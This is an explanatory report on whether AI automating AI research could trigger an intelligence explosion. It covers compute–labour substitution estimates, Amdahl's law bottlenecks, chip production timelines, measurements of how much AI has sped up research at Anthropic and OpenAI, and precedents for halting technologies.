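A shortage of chips matters less if extra thinking can make up for it. Researchers with few chips could spend longer choosing which experiments to run, or learn more from each result. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements if it can't. Their measure of this, the elasticity of substitution (σ), is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. When σ is zero, each unit of one input is useless without a matching unit of the other.

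The table shows total research effort as labour increases from one unit and compute stays fixed at one unit. Labour and compute have equal weight.

| Units of labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | just under 2 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |

With σ at 0.5, multiplying labour by a million doesn't quite double research effort. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, an explosion on fixed chips can happen only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible, because a human workforce of constant size could then have set off an explosion without AI.

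### One set of data, two answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected annual figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 observations in all. They compared the price of compute with researchers' wages and measured each company's compute per employee. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during this period. A company that can replace people with chips should respond by buying far more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the mix.

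The estimate of σ based on raw compute was 2.58. At that value, halving the price of compute relative to wages would lead a company to use about six times as much compute per employee. Compute and labour would be strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

They then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run on models close in size to the company's largest, and estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

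The two answers differ because large experiments became more expensive while computing became cheaper. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, but the largest models need a hundred times as many calculations. An experiment at that size then costs ten times as much. Over the same years, wages were a shrinking share of the companies' research spending. If the relevant input is raw compute, companies bought so much more of it as the price fell that their total spending on it rose, as would happen if compute were a substitute for researchers. If the relevant input is large experiments, companies kept paying for them as the price rose instead of hiring more researchers in their place, so the two must be complements.

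Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The staff figures don't separate researchers from people in operations and product teams. Whitfill and Wu also had almost no data on research compute, so they used a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 to assume that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year.

This assumption weakens the second estimate most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, a company always has enough for the same number of large experiments, so we can't tell from the data what happens when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong". The first estimate is shaky too. When they calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to imply complements. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a margin of error wide enough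 to include values below 1.

### Whether small experiments are enough

The disagreement therefore depends on whether researchers need experiments at nearly full size. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some features of large models by training a series of very small ones, measuring how performance improves with size, and extending the curve. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests.

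But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed gain of this kind raises the ceiling on progress without removing it. If σ is below 1, AI researchers could escape the ceiling only if the experiments they needed kept getting smaller. That could happen, since designing informative experiments is itself a research skill, but no one has measured how fast that skill improves.

Small experiments can also mislead, because some improvements, like the transformer, bring large gains only at large scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example from April 2026. The company asked a team of Claude agents to find out whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week closing roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, their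 result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

Another reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If it halves that compute, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments. But the same improvement usually makes training more efficient too. A company that uses the saving to build a more capable model then needs to test ideas for that model, and those tests take as much compute as before. The company could instead halve the size of its largest training run and run more experiments, but its next model would be weaker than it could have been.

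Chan and colleagues suggest two better ways around the shortage: methods that rely less on compute, and improvements that need no large experiments. Some programming improvements are of the second kind. If an AI rewrites a program to give the same answers faster, testing its output and timing it are enough to show that the change worked.

The stock of chips won't stay fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the world's AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. In the earlier example where software doubles nine times in about 17 months, the AI workforce grows 512-fold, but compute would grow only about 5.5-fold at this rate. If large experiments and labour are strict complements, research effort would grow only as fast as compute, and most of the new researchers would have nothing useful to do.

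### When training data runs short

AI learns from data as well as from experiments, and Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. Expert demonstrations can't make up the shortfall for long, because people will struggle to demonstrate skills they don't have. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic, concluding that the growth of data, chips and power can all continue until 2030, though it lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

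Models can produce their own data where a computer can check their attempts, as in mathematics and programming. This also works in AI research, where an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the model improves. In biology, the agent may have to wait weeks for cells to grow. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to make an explosion uneven than to prevent it, with AI getting much better at AI research while its knowledge of medicine improves only as fast as laboratory experiments allow.

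### The steps that people still do

Even with unlimited chips and data, any work that stays at human speed would limit the pace. This rule is called Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for computers with several processors. If a fraction p of the work is done s times as fast, the whole job is done 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days of the work. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, so it is 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project is only ten times as fast, as in the chip-design example.

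The law assumes that the remaining work stays the same, but automation can add to it. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review became a new bottleneck. An engineer who used to spend one hour a day reading colleagues' code would need eight hours to read eight times as much at the same pace. The company also found that its staff came up with far more ideas, tools and projects than it could pursue.

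Claude now reads every proposed code change before it goes in. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website and missed the rest. A company could also remove the bottleneck of human review by having people read less, and might be tempted to if a rival were making progress. Human review limits the speed only while companies insist on it, but chip factories take time to build whatever a company's policy is.

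AI also does some of the remaining tasks badly. Udinmwen reports that in OpenAI's figures from November 2026, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in inference coding (writing the software that runs finished models). OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

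The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that the gain in any research field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Amdahl's formula shows that the share of work AI does can matter more than its speed. If AI does 90% of the work, making it a thousand times faster instead of ten times raises the overall gain only from 5.3 to 9.9. Increasing its share to 99% at the higher speed raises the gain to 91.

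### When automation spreads to hardware

Bottlenecks might not stop an explosion if automation keeps removing them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one field helps the others. Better software improves chip research, for example, and better chips run more AI. They add a second feedback loop, in which higher economic output pays for more research and computers. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

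The condition depends on labour's share of income, how quickly returns diminish in each technology, and the share of tasks AI has automated in each sector. Under the paper's estimates, automating 13% of tasks in every sector would meet the condition, and automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. In another simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of tasks elsewhere, and the model reaches infinity within six years. Ord's theorem rules that out for any real loop with a minimum generation time, so the result is best read as a sign of very fast acceleration.

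The 13% figure is so low because the basic model sets σ between tasks to exactly 1. As the earlier table showed, output can then grow without limit even if some inputs never increase, so human work slows growth but can't cap it. One reason to doubt that assumption is that machines have taken over far more than 13% of the work people did in 1900, and growth didn't explode. Those machines did little research, but this still suggests that the work left to people becomes more important as everything else gets cheaper.

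Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important. If people keep doing some essential tasks, each additional AI worker adds less than the last and growth trails off. They show that AI can still produce explosive growth if it takes over new tasks fast enough to offset this. Nobody knows whether it will, and Chan and colleagues say there is no good evidence on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks would slow the rest. If the feedback loops were only just strong enough to produce explosive growth, it could take many decades to show in the economy.

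Returns to chip research have diminished much more slowly than those in other fields. In the model, automating one task in chip research therefore does about ten times as much to bring explosive growth closer as automating one task in the production of final goods. An earlier Forethought paper by Davidson and colleagues similarly put the chance that a loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. If these guesses are right, the loops most likely to keep accelerating also take the longest to complete each cycle.

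### How long each step takes

The lengths below are approximate, and the two figures for chips are rough industry norms.

| Step | Current length |
|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | 3 months or more |
| Designing an advanced AI chip | 2 to 3 years |
| Going from a finished design to volume production | about 1 year |
| Building another factory for an existing process | about 1½ years |
| Building a chip complex as a newcomer | 5 to 10 years |

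Epoch AI found that training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but expects this to stop around 2027, when the longest runs reach about nine months. Beyond that length, a company would do better to start later. Algorithms improve about threefold a year and computing power per dollar improves about 1.35-fold, so a run that starts a year later gets roughly four times as much from each day of training. For a fixed finishing date, a run of L years produces a result proportional to L × 4.05^(−L), which is greatest when L is 1/ln 4.05, or about 8.6 months.

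The same formula suggests that training time is a weaker limit on an explosion than it looks. If software progress became ten times as fast, the best length for a training run would fall to about one month, because methods would go out of date so quickly that a longer run would waste time. This assumes that new methods keep arriving, but they might not if researchers had to wait for long training runs to test them. Chan and colleagues add that developers can improve a finished model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch, though nobody knows how far this can go.

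The time needed to produce a new chip is harder to reduce. After designers finish the design of an advanced chip, each wafer spends months in the factory, and engineers have to test the first samples before they order large numbers. Google's first AI chip took only 15 months from the start of design to use in its data centres, but it was much simpler than today's chips.

New factories take longer still. Liu reports in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that in October 2026 TSMC announced another factory in Tainan, which should start production in the first half of 2028. TSMC already knows how to make this kind of chip and has trained staff nearby. By contrast, an analyst in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expects Elon Musk's planned chip complex in Texas to take five to ten years.

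Suppose each cycle of the hardware loop takes three years, with two for design and one for production in existing factories. If AI made design instant, each cycle would still take a year. If computing speed doubled every cycle, it would increase about a thousandfold in a decade instead of roughly eightfold. That would transform AI, but the growth would be much slower than in the explosions people usually describe.

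Companies such as Nvidia release new chips about once a year by having several teams work on overlapping generations. Each chip takes more than a year to develop, so an AI that helps to design one today may have to wait two or three releases before it can run on the result.

The hardware loop could become much shorter only if AI also sped up production. Chan and colleagues mention robots that automate chip factories as one way to do this. But the robots and the machines that print the chips would also need factories, so the first cycles would still take years. The hardware loop is therefore unlikely to start a sudden explosion, but it could prolong one that began in software.

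### What AI has done for chips and code

AI already helps design the chips it runs on. The best-known example is AlphaChip, a Google system for floorplanning, which means deciding where a chip's main blocks should go. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and their colleagues reported that AlphaChip could produce a layout in under six hours that was at least as good as those engineers often needed months to make. Google has used it for several generations of its own AI chips.

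Other chip researchers disputed the paper. A team at the University of California San Diego rebuilt the method in 2023 and found that older techniques and commercial software generally did better. Google's researchers answered that the team had skipped the system's training on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. Igor Markov, another chip researcher, argued that the original comparisons were unfair and that outsiders couldn't reproduce them. *Nature* investigated and let the paper stand, with an addendum. Google still uses the system, which suggests that it is useful, but the company keeps its designs secret, so outsiders can't tell how much better the system is than the alternatives.

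The dispute matters less for the speed of the loop than it seems. If AI removed two months of floorplanning from a three-year path to a working chip, the path would be only about 6% shorter, and even that assumes no other step was holding up the design at the same time.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs, has more clearly measured results. It found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres. It also sped up an important kernel, a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip, by 23%. Whitfill and Wu mention that its improvements cut a language model's training time by 1%, which saves less than a day on a three-month run. Google also reported that the system cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from months of engineers' work to days. This shortened one step of the software loop, but Google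 did not show that its models arrived sooner as a result.

Newer models are far better at such work. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against expecting similar gains in real training, because the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the original program leaves. Engineers have already spent years optimising the programs that train frontier models.

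None of these results shows that AI has shortened a full cycle of either loop. AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve improved particular designs and programs, and sometimes produced them much sooner. To show that a cycle had become shorter, a company would have to compare when successive chips or models were ready and rule out other causes, such as larger budgets or more staff.

### The records that would settle it

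Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how far compute, data, human work and slow processes hold them back. The most useful single figure would be how much compute each company used for research and for training each year, which would replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption that the ratio between the two never changed. OpenAI reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but its compute had also grown, so the record doesn't show whether AI agents need fewer chips to make a discovery.

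Companies could also publish how often improvements that work in small experiments also work at full size. If that rate stayed high as the experiments shrank relative to the largest models, a shortage of chips would only weakly limit progress. If it fell, research would require large experiments, and millions of extra AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for those experiments.

A log of each change to a model would be enough to time the steps people do. It would record how long the change waited for a chip, for a person to review it and for a training run to finish. Chipmakers could keep the same kind of record for each chip, from the first day of design to the first large shipment. If only the design phase got shorter, AI would be speeding up the engineers while the factories still limited how quickly new chips arrived.

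## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

AI companies publish what is easy to count, such as lines of code, staff opinions, test scores and the tasks that agents finish, but none publishes a record of how much sooner each model arrived because of AI. The figures range from a 19% slowdown to a 52-fold speed-up, mostly because they measure different things. An engineer who writes code eight times as fast may still wait three months for a training run. Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on how fast the models themselves improve, which is the hardest thing to measure.

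### Lines of code and staff opinions

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been a few per cent before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. We can't tell from this how much faster the research goes, because the share could reach 80% without any speedup if engineers spent all the time they saved on checking Claude's work.

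The eightfold rise in code merged per engineer is better evidence, because output went up. Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that it still implies Anthropic's researchers became more than twice as productive. Code is one of several inputs to research. If it had a third of the weight and the elasticity of substitution between inputs (σ) were 1, eight times the code would produce 8^(1/3) = 2 times the research. Kwa assumes that today's code is as good as code written before 2025 and no wordier. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

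Some of the extra code also goes into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic had put this work off for a long time, so it probably valued the fixes at less than four years of an engineer's time.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that if the gain were literally fourfold, Anthropic would do equally well if it gave up AI and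 its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

METR (2026) had similar doubts about the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Later figures are higher but no more reliable. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal emoji polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

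The best-known reason to distrust such estimates is a trial that METR ran in early 2025, in which developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The slowdown is out of date because the tools have improved so much. In a follow-up, METR (2026) found some evidence of a speed-up, but it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The original trial is still a reason to distrust self-reports because, as Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, the engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them.

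Even an accurate figure for researchers' productivity would be higher than the effect on AI progress, because research also needs compute. Suppose that labour has a third of the weight and compute has the rest, as in the estimate based on OpenAI's spending. Suppose also that σ is 1 and that progress is proportional to total research effort. With compute unchanged, the pace would rise as follows:

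| Researchers' productivity | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.6 times |
| 8 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 2.3 times |

Todd gets the same result as the top row using a rougher method. In spring 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the true productivity gain at about 1.6 times, and Todd reckoned that this would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. A poll average of 12 and a doubled pace of progress are therefore compatible, although the poll is still poor evidence. If a shortage of chips limits research more than this formula assumes, the figures in the right-hand column are too high.

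### Tests with a fixed goal

Tests avoid the problem of self-reports because every model faces the same task. The speedup Claude achieved on a small training program rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold in under a year. This is good evidence that AI has become superhuman at the part of research where someone else sets the goal and a computer can check each attempt in minutes.

Anthropic has also tested research judgement, which is harder to automate. It found 129 moments in real sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It then showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. The suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, was judged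 better 51% of the time, compared with 64% for Mythos Preview.

This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the researcher had made a poor choice in every case. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step had been good, the models won only about 20% of the time. The overall result depends on how often researchers choose poorly. If they did so in one decision out of five, an AI with these scores would beat them about 29% of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% is probably real, but with 129 cases each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

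METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours. The horizon therefore rose 180-fold in two years, doubling roughly every three months. Anthropic estimates that the doubling time has fallen from seven months to four. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's data, finds that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of compute spending and companies can no longer scale it up so quickly.

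A 12-hour horizon is less useful to a researcher than it sounds. Todd gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at a 50% success rate but only one hour at 80%, so anyone who gives it a day's work has to check the result carefully. The tests can also be too lenient. According to METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates, maintainers of the software in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed its automatic checks.

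Time horizons are also nearing the upper end of what METR's tasks can measure. METR could say only that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. A long horizon is a sign of what AI can do, but we can't work out from it how much faster a laboratory gets its next model.

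### Work that researchers hand to agents

Records of everyday work address that question more directly. According to Anthropic, AI did 1% of the company's research and development autonomously in March 2026 and 26% in August. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to doing all of it by the end of that year. The forecast relies on only five months of data and assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI already does.

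OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, their combined running time was less than the time people worked. But an agent can run for hours without finding anything useful, so running time is a better measure of how much the company uses agents than of how much they contribute to its research.

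The kind of work matters more. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by research activity, every category had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. Technical help had grown a lot, and posts to one of the main internal technical support channels declined. A team that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments stopped doing so.

OpenAI's agents also still need supervision. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen reports that success varies widely by task, with agents usually succeeding at checking on training runs and usually failing at complex inference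 coding.

These success rates could overstate or understate how capable the agents are. Researchers choose what to delegate, so the tasks may be easier than research in general. But researchers also delegate harder work as agents improve, which holds the success rate down. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which probably removed much of the open-ended work. The company expects the overall pace of research to rise by less than these measures do.

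### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The most direct evidence comes from comparing successive models. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident of this because its models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests. Brinsa adds that a private version of the report gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's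 early warning threshold.

METR's own assessment of Anthropic followed in November. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not use the models. METR took no payment for the work.

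Its main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's best models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, and other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, most of which fitted the data about equally well. Including unreleased models also makes a large difference. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. With the newer internal models included, a lasting change looks more likely.

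METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, the main estimate would overstate the later acceleration.

Outsiders can't settle this from the published report, because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress. According to METR, Anthropic said these details could help other developers go faster, which is a plausible reason but also a convenient one. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Most but not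 all of the team endorsed the conclusion that progress had roughly doubled.

Despite these problems, METR's estimate is the best available because it measures research output rather than research activity. It applies to well-specified tasks, and how far it extends to open-ended work is unknown.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the increase in speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, or about 1.3 times as fast if the all-developer figure is right. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

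Anthropic's employees disagree about the causes. Brinsa reports that one researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both could be true, and AI may have made the new staff productive sooner.

The strongest objection to METR's guess comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024). OpenAI's models also started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited AI agents with that acceleration, because agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not change in 2024 but rose by a similar factor in late 2025. If coding agents had added a second acceleration to the first, the best models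 in the industry should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, progress at each company seems to have sped up only once, which suggests that Anthropic may have made the same change in training later.

Epoch AI also dates the industry's acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. The acceleration appears in three of the four measures Epoch AI examined. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, so this result also fits the idea that a change in training, rather than faster research, caused the 2024 jump.

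This objection is about the cause of Anthropic's acceleration and doesn't change the estimate of 1.9. METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors mattered in late 2025 and AI's share grew during 2026. If a new training method caused the acceleration, the pace should rise once and then stay roughly constant, but if AI caused it, the pace should keep rising as AI gets better at research.

### OpenAI's pretraining record and the rate of discoveries

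In November 2026, OpenAI published a longer record, the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has never seen, in this case code from OpenAI's own codebase, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The logarithm of perplexity, the usual form of the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that the models gave to the correct next piece of text grew on average by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterwards.

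A sevenfold change in this slope does not mean that research became seven times faster. The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a more ordinary cause. OpenAI had reportedly failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. It succeeded in about March 2026, with a model that Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the company then applied a backlog of human ideas and unused compute over several months, the loss would fall sharply without any help from AI. gw treats this as the explanation that others must improve on, but does not claim that it is proven. It fits the timing well, and if it is right, the fall should slow down once the backlog is gone.

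Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. If a company improved only that stage, its loss would not change, however much better its models became at research.

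The reverse seems to have happened at OpenAI. METR noted on 5 December that the company's loss had broken its trend while two indices of general capability had not. It suggested that models may differ in how well they use additional output, which matters when they reason at length but doesn't affect the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures") stresses that this is only a hypothesis. For now, the loss record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has improved much faster than before, but it only weakly supports AI as the reason.

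Counting discoveries is a way to check AI's effect on research without relying on company records. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public time series of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate. Anyone can repeat such a study, and it counts real results, such as new theorems and software flaws, rather than benchmark scores. But the number of discoveries also rises when more people look for them or when companies spend more on the search. Of the three fields, only algorithms feeds directly into better AI, so the number of new theorems could rise sharply while the pace of AI research barely changed.

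### Why a doubled pace is not yet a self-sustaining loop

If better tools double the pace of research only once, progress continues at twice the old rate and every later model arrives sooner. In a self-sustaining loop, the extra progress produces AI that speeds up research further, and this repeats without additional staff or chips. Anthropic's acceleration could be a one-time gain or the start of such a loop.

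Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links and asks what METR's findings reveal about each:

- **From better AI to more research labour.** AI's contribution to research grew a great deal while capability rose by about two years' worth of old progress, so Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he did.
- **From more labour to more research effort.** Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra chips. It doesn't count against a shortage that would begin to matter only at several times today's pace, and Davidson finds that view more plausible.
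- **From more effort to better AI.** Some of the acceleration came from progress being easier than he had expected, so he thinks this link is a little stronger too.

Overall, he thinks the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way". On his account of the causes, someone who doubts that AI supplied much of the extra labour has to explain the faster progress in another way. Unless hiring or compute for experiments also sped up, research must have become more productive, which strengthens the last link. nostalgebraist's explanation only partly fits, because a new training method that works once doesn't guarantee that later research will be equally productive.

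*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) emphasises that METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. Davidson gives this less weight because METR was not confident about it. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although staff described "signs of life". The feedback loop therefore still depends on people, and published estimates suggest it may be either well short of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration or just past it.

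The next year should help to show whether the pace of AI progress is falling, holding steady or rising. The table starts from a doubled pace and shows how many months of progress at the old rate a company would make if the pace fell by 20% each quarter, stayed the same or rose by 25% each quarter.

| Months from now | Pace falls | Pace stays doubled | Pace rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
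| 6 | 10.8 | 12 | 13.5 |
| 9 | 14.6 | 18 | 22.9 |
| 12 | 17.7 | 24 | 34.6 |

After six months the three paths are still close together. Even after a year, measurements as noisy as METR's would barely distinguish them, since its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 means that one year could contain anywhere from 18 to 34 months of progress at the old rate. More precise estimates will require harder tests and, preferably, results from several companies. If the loop is operating across the industry, the all-developer figure of 1.4 should rise too.

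A rising pace alone would not be enough evidence, because faster hiring or more chips could also cause it. Stronger evidence would be a pace that keeps rising each quarter while staff and compute grow no faster than before. A steady pace at about twice the old rate would better fit nostalgebraist's explanation, and a falling pace would suggest that companies had been working through a backlog. Even a pace that kept rising might depend on the steady arrival of new chips, so proving that the loop could sustain itself would require an experiment with no new chips.

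Launch dates are a poor guide here because a model may help researchers inside a company for months before its public release. METR instead used the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. If all the leading companies published these internal dates along with each model's scores, outsiders could see whether new generations were arriving faster and whether the gains between them were shrinking.

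## Can the development of AI be halted?

If new measurements showed that AI research was speeding itself up, some governments would want to stop it. People who call AGI inevitable think these governments would fail, because nobody can stop everyone from developing AI. But people have slowed or given up other technologies that promised large gains, which is some evidence against this view.

### Technologies that people left alone

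The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases of technologies that someone could have expected to gain from but chose not to pursue because of concerns about harm to others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, has studied three such cases.

The largest example of a forgone technology is geoengineering, which would put particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this could stop or reverse global warming for $1–10 billion a year, with benefits of roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Large countries don't do it because there is too little research to show that the risks are small. Most climate scientists oppose the research, and some environmental groups campaign against individual experiments.

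Nuclear power spread widely after the 1950s, but Italy banned it, and safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that the countries that held back lost $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year. Another case is the challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one took place only after several vaccines had passed ordinary trials.

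AI Impacts concedes in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that it is unclear who would have collected these gains. A drug company, for example, might have earned little more by selling its vaccine a month earlier. Geoengineering is harder to explain this way, because a large country acting alone would gain at least tens of billions of dollars a year, more than the programme would cost. AI companies expect to collect the profits themselves, so they have more reason to resist a ban than most of the people in these cases did.

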